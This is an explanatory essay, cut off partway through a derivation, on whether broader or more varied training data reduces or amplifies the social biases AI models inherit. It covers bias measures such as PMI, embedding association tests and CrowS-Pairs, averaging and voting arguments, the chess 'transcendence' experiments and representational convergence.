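# Does broader training data reduce or amplify the bias that AI models inherit?

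## What do "broad data" and "inherited bias" mean?

AI models such as chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers learn from text, pictures and recordings that people made. The models pick up the skews in this material along with its grammar and facts. If most nurses in a model's training text are women, the model will tend to write "she" when a story mentions a nurse. An inherited bias is a skew in a model's behaviour that comes from a skew in its training data.

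Researchers disagree about what happens to such biases when the training data become more varied. Some argue that a model that learns from millions of writers with different prejudices can avoid being limited to any one writer's perspective. Others argue that nearly all the writers share many of the same prejudices, so adding more writers only reinforces those prejudices in the model, which may even exaggerate them. "Broad" and "bias" each have several meanings, and the answer can depend on which ones are meant.

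### How a model learns from a corpus

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from a body of text called a corpus, which training software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Some models, such as Google's BERT, learn instead by filling in words hidden within a sentence. Neither procedure distinguishes facts from prejudices. If "the nurse said that" continues with "she" in seven out of ten cases in the corpus, the model minimizes its error by giving "she" a probability of about 70%.

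A model turns every input into a vector, a list of numbers called the input's representation. Inputs that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The simplest case is a word embedding, which has one fixed vector per word. These vectors are computed from co-occurrence, which is how often two words (or, in captioned pictures, a word and an image feature) appear together in the data. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) studied GloVe, an existing embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text, with 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens.

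A CLIP-style model, named after a system that OpenAI released in 2021, represents images and text in the same vector space. It learns from pairs of images and captions. Training pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from those of the other captions in the same batch (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*).

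Learning from a huge corpus in this way is called pretraining. Post-training comes later and shapes how the model answers people. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the open model family OLMo 2, whose post-training consists of practice on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then on tasks with checkable results. A shorter "mid-training" stage comes between pretraining and post-training.

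The sampling temperature also affects what a model writes once it is in use. Software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a lower temperature makes the draw favour probable tokens more strongly. At a temperature of 1, a 70:30 split between "she" and "he" stays 70:30. At 0.5 it becomes roughly 84:16, and close to zero the model writes "she" every time.

### Size, breadth, balance and independence

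"More data" can refer to any of four properties of a dataset. Size is the number of examples. Breadth is how many sources, groups, languages, situations and tasks the examples cover. Balance is how evenly the examples divide among groups. Independence is how much of the material the sources produced without copying each other or a common model.

Suppose a company wants software that recognises breakfasts. It starts with 1,000 photographs by 1,000 people, 100 in each of ten countries. In each of the table's other rows, one property changes and the number of photographers stays at 1,000.

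| Dataset | Photographs | Countries | Division between countries | How people lay the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 100 each | As they like |
| Larger | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 each | As they like |
| Broader | 1,000 | 50 | 20 each | As they like |
| Less balanced | 1,000 | 10 | 910 from one, 10 from each other country | As they like |
| Less independent | 1,000 | 10 | 100 each | All copy one magazine cover |

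The larger set gives a more exact picture of breakfast in ten countries but no information about any other country. The broader set covers forty more countries but has only twenty photographs for each. A model trained on the unbalanced set could do well on 91% of its training pictures without learning anything about nine of the countries. If everyone has copied the same cover, a thousand photographs hold little more information about how people lay a table than one does.

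In real collections these properties tend to vary together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ghate and colleagues tried to separate them for 131 CLIP-style models by treating dataset size and choice of dataset as distinct predictors of bias. Choice of dataset was the strongest predictor in their analysis.

A large dataset is not necessarily a broad one. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that collecting images arbitrarily, as the makers of many modern datasets do, "will almost certainly yield biased results". One of its examples is that people pose when they know they are being photographed. A model trained only on posed pictures may do badly on candid ones. The candid pictures are out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from outside the range of the training data, and adding more posed pictures would not change that.

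### Errors, associations and opinions

One kind of inherited bias is a performance disparity, a difference in a model's error rate between groups, regions or languages. If a voice assistant mishears 5% of words from London speakers and 15% from Glaswegians, the disparity is ten percentage points.

A model can show zero disparity between groups because it performs equally badly for all of them. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) had small language models predict from census records whether a person earned over $50,000. They measured disparity as the larger of two gaps between Black and white people, one in how often the model correctly predicted a high income and the other in how often it wrongly predicted one. Without worked examples in the prompt, Google's Gemma-3-1B was right exactly half the time, no better than chance, and the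 gap was zero. With four examples, chosen evenly across races and incomes, accuracy rose to 66% and the gap to 0.12.

An association bias is a learned link between a social group and a trait, role or value. For example, an image generator has this bias if it draws a woman nearly every time someone asks for "a nurse", even if each picture depicts a nurse well.

A model has a viewpoint bias when its answers match the opinions of some groups more closely than those of others. For example, a chatbot's advice on banning cars from a city centre might be closer to the views of young city-dwellers than to those of retired villagers. An error rate can't detect this bias because the question has no agreed answer. Distinguishing between kinds of bias matters in practice because different kinds have responded differently to scale in experiments with larger datasets.

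### Copying a skew and enlarging it

A model trained on the corpus in which 70% of the nurses are "she" has inherited the skew if it also writes "she" for 70% of its nurses. If it writes "she" for 90% of them, it shows bias amplification, which means the skew in its outputs is larger than the skew in its training data. Researchers have several formal measures of that excess. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites earlier experiments in which models that label objects and actions in images showed more gender bias than their training datasets.

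Some skews in training data mirror the world. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how much closer each of 50 job titles was to female words than to male words in the GloVe word embedding. This measure correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in US labour statistics. The embedding reflected the gender makeup of the American workforce fairly accurately, but an accurate average can still lead to an unfair guess about a particular man who works as a nurse.

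Other skews reflect only what people choose to write down or photograph, which researchers call reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, repeat the well-known example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because everyone already knows that people breathe. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

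Captions leave out most of what a picture contains. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) counted about eight main objects per picture in a set of 500 thoroughly labelled photographs, of which a caption named 2.7 on average. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) found that captions mentioned the most neglected type of object only about half as often as it appeared.

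Kamath and colleagues attribute such gaps to people saying what is useful to a listener and leaving out the rest. For example, someone posting a photo writes "at the game today!" without counting the 37 people in it. The researchers searched LAION-2B, a web-scale collection of captioned images, for words about position, then checked a sample by hand to see how often those words described the picture. They estimate that spatial relations appear in about 0.1% of captions, while the word "black" appears in 3.2%. Adding captions translated from other languages did not improve models' spatial reasoning, a result one would expect if speakers of every language leave out the same things.

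Some reporting biases are easier to overcome. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects, which writers seldom state. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerated the skew in the text, but Liu and colleagues concluded that very large ones could overcome some of it. Colour may be an easy case, at least for models that also process images. Kamath and colleagues point out that black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model can generalise less from one example of "before" to another.

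### Pointwise mutual information

To compare a model's associations with those in its corpus, researchers need a number for the corpus. Raw co-occurrence counts won't do, because common words appear alongside everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two things appear together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

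P(u) and P(v) are the shares of the text that contain each word, and P(u, v) is the share that contains both. In a corpus of 10,000 sentences, "nurse" might appear in 100, "she" in 2,000 and both words in 60, giving probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.006. If the words were independent, they would appear in the same sentence with probability 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The observed probability is three times as high, so the PMI is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A PMI of zero would mean no association, and a negative PMI would mean that the words appear together less often than if they were independent.

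Yahia and colleagues count two words as appearing together when they are within 40 words of each other. They add one to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when a pair never occurs. To measure the stereotype that Italians are lazy, they subtract the PMI of "Italy" with "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" with "lazy". A positive result means that the corpus leans towards the stereotype.

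### The embedding association test

For the model's side of the comparison, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues adapted a test from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they are quicker when a pairing feels natural, such as flowers with pleasant words. The researchers replaced reaction time with the closeness of word vectors. The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y (flowers and insects, say), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant). Each target word w gets a score:

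s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. So s is positive for a word that lies closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

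The numerator is the gap between the average scores for flowers and insects. The denominator is the spread of all the scores, and dividing by it puts different tests on one scale, from −2 to 2. Suppose two flowers score 0.10 and 0.06 and two insects score −0.04 and −0.08. The gap is 0.14, the spread is about 0.073, and d is about 1.9. To check whether a result could be luck, the researchers regroup the target words in every possible way and count how often the gap is larger.

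In GloVe word embeddings, flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, with an effect size of d = 1.50. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (d = 1.81). European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41). This last result reflects an attitude in the text and doesn't correspond to any labour statistic.

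The same formula works on a CLIP-style model, where X can hold photographs and A can hold words. Dividing all four scores in the flower example by ten leaves d at 1.9, so a large d shows that two sets separate cleanly, not that they lie far apart. The choice of words also affects the results. When Ghate and colleagues switched to pleasant and unpleasant words that people had rated beforehand, the variance of their text-only results fell by about a third. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing d with the effect sizes of human tests, because the "subjects" here are words.

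### Paired-sentence tests

Word lists are artificial, so other tests use whole sentences. For *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), American crowdworkers wrote 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and age. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, for example, one sentence calls a discovery surprising coming from a female astrophysicist, and the other says the same of a male one. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A model that favoured neither kind of sentence would score 50%. BERT scored 60.5%, and two other models of its generation scored 64.1% and 67.0%.

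The word "John" would raise a sentence's probability simply because it is more common than "Shaniqua". Nangia and colleagues therefore measure only the probability of the words that both sentences share, given the words that differ.

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, keep the group fixed and vary the trait. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model favours "soft" over "determined", and again 50 is ideal. "Fish" is there because a model that picks at random also scores 50. A separate language score, lms, records how often the model favours a sensible option over the nonsensical one, and a combined score joins it to the stereotype score, ss:

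icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A fluent model with no lean gets 100, a random one gets 50, and one that always picks the stereotype gets 0.

A score near 50 can thus mean that a model is fair or that it can't do the task. Tenorio and colleagues found this problem with a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Their models scored close to 50, but one of them correctly answered only 31 to 36% of the questions that had a clear answer, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing among three options. A model that can't do the task doesn't always score exactly 50, either. Yahia and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model before any training, and it favoured the stereotyped sentence in 46% of CrowS-Pairs items overall, but in 57% of those about gender and only 21% of those about religion. Because the model was untrained, these figures must come from the sentences themselves, probably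 from how their words split into tokens. After 20,000 training steps, the overall score had reached 58%.

An average can also hide bias, because a model with strong stereotypes on half the pairs and equally strong reversed ones on the rest would score a perfect 50. Scores for single categories are also unstable. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models' scores on physical appearance, which has just 72 pairs, spanned 19 percentage points, while their overall scores spanned four.

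The scores also don't reliably predict what a model will write. Tenorio and colleagues tested VaultGemma, a model trained to limit the influence of any single document. It scored 58% on CrowS-Pairs, against 63% for Gemma-3-1B, a model of the same size without that limit. But when both models continued sentences about men and women, the difference in emotional tone between the two groups was 2.15 percentage points for VaultGemma and 0.40 for Gemma-3-1B on one set of prompts. On the other set, VaultGemma had the smaller difference.

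Nangia and colleagues caution that a low score does not show a model to be unbiased, and that their pairs cover only stereotypes familiar in the United States. The tests measure association bias, so a model could pass them and still transcribe Glaswegian speech poorly. They also don't measure bias in the training data. A model that scores 60% could have been trained on a corpus that is more or less skewed than the model itself, so telling inheritance from amplification requires measuring the same skew in the data and in the outputs.

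## Can learning from many people cancel out their individual biases?

The optimistic view of broad training data begins with the limits of any one person. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each person sees the world from one position, with one upbringing, one set of languages and one circle of acquaintances.
2. A large corpus contains text from many such positions.
3. Training fits a model to all of that text, not to any one writer's share of it.
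4. So the model can be more general than any of the people who wrote the text.

In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, disputed Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that a model which only predicts human text might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever said one could ask a good enough model what someone with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. He thought the model could extrapolate to such a person from "the data of regular people", even if nobody like that exists. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) gives a simpler reason, which is that models train on far more text than any human sees, so they have more to memorise and perhaps to combine.

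Neither of them was talking about prejudice, but Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They point out that a language model learns to mimic a group of people "with individual capacities, predilections, and biases", and that a group can outdo its members by voting, which averages out each member's bias. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applies averaging to values. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wants ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view" (Fortune, 2025). He doesn't expect broad data to achieve this alone. He says the base model, before post-training, reflects "the collective of humanity, good and bad", and that OpenAI then adds a code of behaviour on which he and the board have the final say.

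Few people would deny that everyone's views are shaped by their circumstances. The premise that the corpus represents many perspectives is less certain, because a billion pages can come mostly from a few kinds of people. Even if all three premises hold, "more general" can mean that a model has a wider range or that its usual answers are less biased. A model that has fitted text by Norwegian fishermen and Brazilian judges can write like either, so its range is wider than theirs. This follows almost directly from how training works. But the model's usual answer to a question may not be less biased than a fisherman's or a judge's. If the fishermen and the judges share a prejudice, the model can imitate both perfectly and repeat the prejudice each time.

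Nolfi (2023) argues in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* that models trained to predict human text acquire only abilities that people already have, because human minds shaped the language and human abilities are enough to understand it. He allows that models may use those abilities better than people. When Sutskever spoke to Patel again in November 2025, he sounded more cautious, suggesting that poor generalisation might help explain why models did better on tests than in real use.

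### What averaging removes

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists five ways an AI could outdo the people it imitates. The simplest is that averaging people's answers reduces the noise in them.

Suppose three people guess the weight of a pig that weighs 100 kilograms. They say 80, 110 and 125, which average 105. The squared errors of the three guesses are 400, 100 and 625, with a mean of 375, while the squared error of the average guess is only 25. The difference, 350, is the variance of the guesses, meaning their mean squared distance from 105. The same relation holds for any set of guesses:

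mean squared error of the people = squared error of their average + variance of their guesses

Averaging removes only the variance among guesses, not a bias they share. Suppose three people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram pig. All three learned from the same butcher, who overestimates, so each guess is 30 kilograms higher than it would otherwise have been. They say 110, 140 and 155, which average 135. Averaging removes the variance of 350 but leaves a squared error of 1,225. The person who said 110 is much closer to the true weight than the group's average is.

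People's errors are independent if you can't use one person's error to predict anyone else's. In a big group, independent errors point in different directions and largely cancel out. Shared errors point the same way in most people, so adding more people doesn't remove them. For example, one writer's grudge against dentists is close to an independent error, while a stereotype that most writers of a language hold is a shared one.

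Cunningham also separates several senses of "superhuman". The average guess can't do worse, in squared error, than people do on average. It may or may not beat the best person, and it has little chance of beating whoever is best at each question, which he calls "super-strong" performance. He thinks super-strong performance would take more than averaging. A model might fill gaps between different people's answers, start from better assumptions about what patterns to expect, or use knowledge that people rely on but can't state.

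### Why a faithful copy can't beat its best source

A language model doesn't average guesses before it writes. If a third of its training text gives the pig's weight as 80, a third as 110 and a third as 125, a well-trained model writes each number a third of the time. Its mean squared error is then 375, the same as the three people's.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this. They imagine *k* "experts", a word that covers anyone whose output is in the training data, however unskilled. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i produces the output y with probability fᵢ(y|x). A reward function scores every output, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns over a set of test inputs. Transcendence is the case in which the trained model, f̂, earns more than the best expert:

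R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example, and that the model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. The model that predicts such data best is the plain average of the experts' probabilities. Because the average reward is linear in those probabilities,

R(f̂) = [ R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ) ] / k ≤ max R(fᵢ)

An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that perfectly imitates an equal mix of them finds it 60% of the time.

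Lowering the sampling temperature changes the result. At temperature T, software normally raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T)

Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, but in both formulas the probability of the most likely output approaches 1 as T approaches zero.

Suppose two players face a position with one good move. Each plays it 40% of the time, but one otherwise blunders with the rook and the other with the queen. In the average of the two, the good move has a probability of 40% and each blunder has 30%. A model that learns this average plays the good move 68% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, and almost always at temperatures close to zero, although both players usually get the position wrong. Lowering the temperature works like a vote in which each player can split a ballot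 between several moves and the most popular move wins. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the winning moves earn a higher average reward than the best expert does.

### The chess experiment

To see whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on chess games from Lichess, a free online chess site. Each model was a 50-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves. The researchers did not give them a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

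The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

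Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the model with the limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders at moments that matter.

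Zhang and colleagues suspected that the strongest group of players was too uniform for a vote to help. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. To test this, they sampled a million games from each dataset and selected positions that occurred more than 100 times. For each position, they calculated the entropy of the moves people chose, which is higher when players spread their choices over more moves. Average entropy was highest in the dataset with the limit of 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

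The results follow the predicted order, but they come from only three datasets, in which skill and diversity changed together. Better players agree more partly because they more often find the same good move. The positions also came mostly from openings and endgames, since hardly any position from the middle of a game occurs 100 times. A small model that isn't shown the board might also reach its limit near 1500, where the other two models ended up.

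A toy problem in the same paper gives cleaner evidence because the researchers varied the experts' diversity directly. Five simulated experts sorted points into ten classes, each using the correct rule with random noise added. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the noise made the experts differ widely and the temperature was low. But the researchers generated each expert's noise separately, so the errors were independent by design.

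Zhang and colleagues describe this as removing "diverse human biases and errors", but the biases in their experiments are tendencies to play bad moves or mislabel points. None of the experiments measured social stereotypes. The researchers add that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

### When the voters share an error

If 101 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. Under the same theorem, if each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

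| Independent voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding voters makes a majority more likely to choose whichever answer its members already lean toward. If each person is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 such people is much less likely to be right than one of them alone.

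Real groups do better on some questions than on others. Suppose each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions and only 30% of the time on the rest, because of a common misconception. A majority of 101 voters is then right on almost all the easier questions and wrong on almost all the others. Its overall accuracy is about 75%, not 98%, and adding a million more voters with the same misconception wouldn't raise it.

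A low temperature exaggerates a stereotype in the same way. Suppose a model has learned from its corpus to call an engineer "he" with a probability of 60% and "she" with 40%. At a temperature of 0.2, the software raises both probabilities to the fifth power, which gives 0.078 and 0.010, then rescales them to about 88% and 12%. This is bias amplification, and it happens even if training copied the corpus exactly.

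Lowering the temperature below 1 removes blunders from chess, but it also turns a moderate stereotype into a strong one. Temperature scaling depends only on probabilities, so it amplifies a popular prejudice in the same way as a popular good move. Returning the temperature to 1 would stop this amplification but also bring back the blunders.

Questions of opinion may have no right answer for a vote to find. If 60% of the relevant text favours banning cars from a city centre, a model at very low temperature always favours the ban, and the other 40% has no effect on its answer. The kind of average Altman wants would partly reflect the minority view, but somebody has to choose the weights. Otherwise, people who write more count for more. Altman conceded to Carlson that nobody could get this balance perfectly right.

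### Learning from the right people

Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote can't always correct them. They describe three ways a model could still outperform its sources. The vote, which they call skill denoising, requires uncorrelated errors. Skill selection requires people to write mostly about what they know. Skill generalization requires facts that fit together and enough examples of how to combine them.

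To test the routes, the researchers built a fictional world by taking the structure of a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replacing the names with made-up ones. This ensured that no model could already have been trained on the facts. They then had simulated experts write short paragraphs about this world and trained existing language models on those paragraphs.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random selection of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained on data from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts. It answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

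The number of possible answers explains why this result differs from the table, where voters who are right 40% of the time nearly always lose. In the fictional world, a wrong answer could be any of many names, so the mistakes scattered, and a right answer with 20 votes could beat wrong ones with one or two votes each. Stereotypes don't usually scatter this way. A choice between "he" and "she" has only one wrong answer, and a shared culture pushes many people towards the same answer.

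Skill selection can work even where most people are wrong, if the people who are right do most of the writing. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions correctly and 50% of questions about cars, and a mechanic does the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time across both subjects. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies that text faithfully is right 86% of the time on both subjects, so it beats both people overall even without lowering the temperature. If each instead writes 90% of the text on the other's subject, the model is right only 54% of the time.

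For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a model which copies the text faithfully can beat both only if

average over questions of [ r(a) − r(b) ] × [ g(a) − g(b) ] > 0

where r is how well an expert does on a question and g is the expert's share of the text about it. In words, whoever knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it.

Their experiment split the fictional world into 5,000 topics. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert had only 1% of the facts right. It did better the more closely the experts kept to their own topics. However, the simulated experts were quite disciplined, since even in the loosest setting they were five times as likely to write down a fact from a topic they had fully mastered as one from a topic they had entirely wrong.

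Cunningham notes that on the internet, the most talkative people may be the least accurate on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience. He points out that a model answers questions about water like a hydrologist but questions about astrology like an astrologer. Prejudice could spread in the same way. If most of the text about a small immigrant community comes from people who complain about it, a model that reproduces the usual text about it will repeat the complaints. Adding text from the community itself might help, but adding more text in the same proportions would not.

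### Combining what no one person knows

Selection requires that someone in the data has the right answer, while skill generalization concerns questions that nobody in the data could answer alone. For example, one expert may know that a character was born in a certain town, and another may know who founded that town. A model that has learned both facts could combine them to work out who founded the character's birthplace.

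Abreu and colleagues tested this with a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They gave it the single facts and 80,000 examples of combined facts that fell within one expert's knowledge. On combinations that required knowledge from two experts, it answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which words tend to occur together. Rewriting the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%, but varying the wording of the combined facts had no effect. Adding more combined examples helped more than varying the wording, and accuracy rose steadily with their number. When the model could write out the intermediate step, its accuracy passed 60%.

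Models might also learn from events that people recorded but did not understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars but never discovered the laws behind them. A model that had to predict the next entry in his journal would do better the more accurately it captured how planets move, regardless of what Brahe believed. The supplement acknowledges that language models trained on orbital data have so far failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

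If learning from many people did cancel out their biases, a model's answer might depend on how people ask the question. Cunningham suggests that a model asked where Venus will be on a given date might answer from the accepted human theory, but might follow the real pattern if asked to complete an observer's log entry for that date.

Including sales figures and exam results in a corpus, alongside opinions about who is good at selling or mathematics, could also help a model counter biases in those opinions. Adding a new kind of record could reduce bias more than adding another million opinions. But records can be biased too, and a model could learn the pattern in the figures while still repeating the stereotype in ordinary conversation.

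### A conjecture that most mathematicians believed

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

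In disproving the unit distance conjecture, the model seems to have avoided an error that many, though not all, mathematicians shared. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians widely believed the conjecture. Timothy Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it, and Thomas Bloom thinks that most of the human effort probably went into trying to prove it. Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning and found that most of it was an attempt to build a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman had also briefly looked for a counterexample, but made no progress.

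Broad knowledge is a more likely explanation for the disproof than a majority vote, since a vote among mathematicians would have upheld the conjecture. The construction depends on algebraic number theory, which studies generalisations of the whole numbers and seems remote from points on a plane. According to Bloom, a human would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe in extending Erdős's grid to other number systems, and know the relevant theory well. Gowers credits AI with an "encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics" that helps it find surprising connections. Finding such connections resembles how Abreu and colleagues' models combined facts from different experts.

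But the same mathematicians also credit the AI's persistence. Bloom writes of "superhuman levels of patience", and Tsimerman suggests that AI systems can explore difficult constructions for longer without getting overwhelmed. Neither ability comes from more varied sources. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous results in mathematics have come from running AI on whole lists of problems, of which it solves some. OpenAI's model found its disproof during a test on a collection of Erdős problems.

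OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it did not train specifically for mathematics or aim at this problem. The announcement does not describe the training data or how much reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, contributed to the model's abilities. Bowman lists reinforcement learning as a separate reason why models can outperform people, and it can work even without human examples. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and surpassed its predecessor AlphaGo, which had studied human games and already played better than the best humans.

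Mathematics also offers a check that most social questions lack, because a valid counterexample disproves a conjecture no matter how many people believe it. No proof can settle which view of a car ban a chatbot should favour. Even in mathematics, researchers who wanted to find out how much broad training data contributed would need to compare two models trained by the same method, only one of which had seen any algebraic number theory. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include this comparison.

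## Does more varied data lead models to one shared picture of the world?

Voting, selection and combination all depend on what the people in the training data know, but another argument for broad data is based on the world those people describe. Photographs of a harbour, written accounts of it and recordings of its foghorns all come from the same harbour. The more of this material a model has to account for, the fewer ways it may have to do so, and models trained on different data might therefore come to represent the world in the same way.

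*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when their data and training goals differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and mistake them for the world. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks increasingly recover the reality behind them.

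Huh and colleagues compare models by which inputs each one places close together, because two models' vectors can have different lengths and point in unrelated directions. Suppose a vision model places a photograph of a tugboat near one of a ferry and far from one of a violin. If a language model arranges the photographs' captions the same way, the two models are similar by this measure.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more image tasks also represented images more similarly to each other. It also compared vision models with language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of Wikipedia captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the matching pictures.

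### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A model that only has to tell tugboats from violins can check for water. If it also has to tell tugboats from ferries and estimate the size of the crew, checking for water is no longer enough. Every training example adds a similar constraint, and predicting the next word of varied text amounts to many tasks at once.

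Another proposed cause is capacity. If a best representation exists, a bigger model is more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small models may learn different approximations. The last proposed cause is a tendency towards simple solutions. A big model could fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways, but deep networks tend towards simple fits, and the researchers think this tendency is stronger in bigger networks.

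Of these causes, only the number of tasks has much to do with the breadth of the training data. Comparisons of finished models can't isolate its effect, because developers usually change the size, data and training method together. The next section describes an experiment with city coordinates that gives more control.

Extra tasks also rule out a skewed representation only if the skew makes the model fail at some of them. If every task comes from text in which nurses are mostly women, a representation that links nurses with women helps with all of them.

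### From co-occurrence to similarity

Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation would be in an idealised world that consists of a sequence of separate events, such as thunder and rain. A camera or a writer turns each event into an observation, and two events co-occur if they happen within a certain time of each other.

The derivation concerns contrastive learners, which include CLIP-style models. In the simplest version, the learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell which pairs really occurred close together and which are random combinations. It scores each pair with the dot product f(a) · f(b), multiplying the vectors for the two observations entry by entry and adding up the results. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real.

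Suppose thunder makes up 5% of observations and rain 20%, and 4% of the real pairs combine thunder with rain. Random pairing would produce that combination only 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2). If the learner sees equal numbers of real and random pairs, the odds that a thunder-and-rain pair is real are four to one, and the best score is log₂ 4 = 2. This is also the PMI of thunder and rain. In general,

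f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

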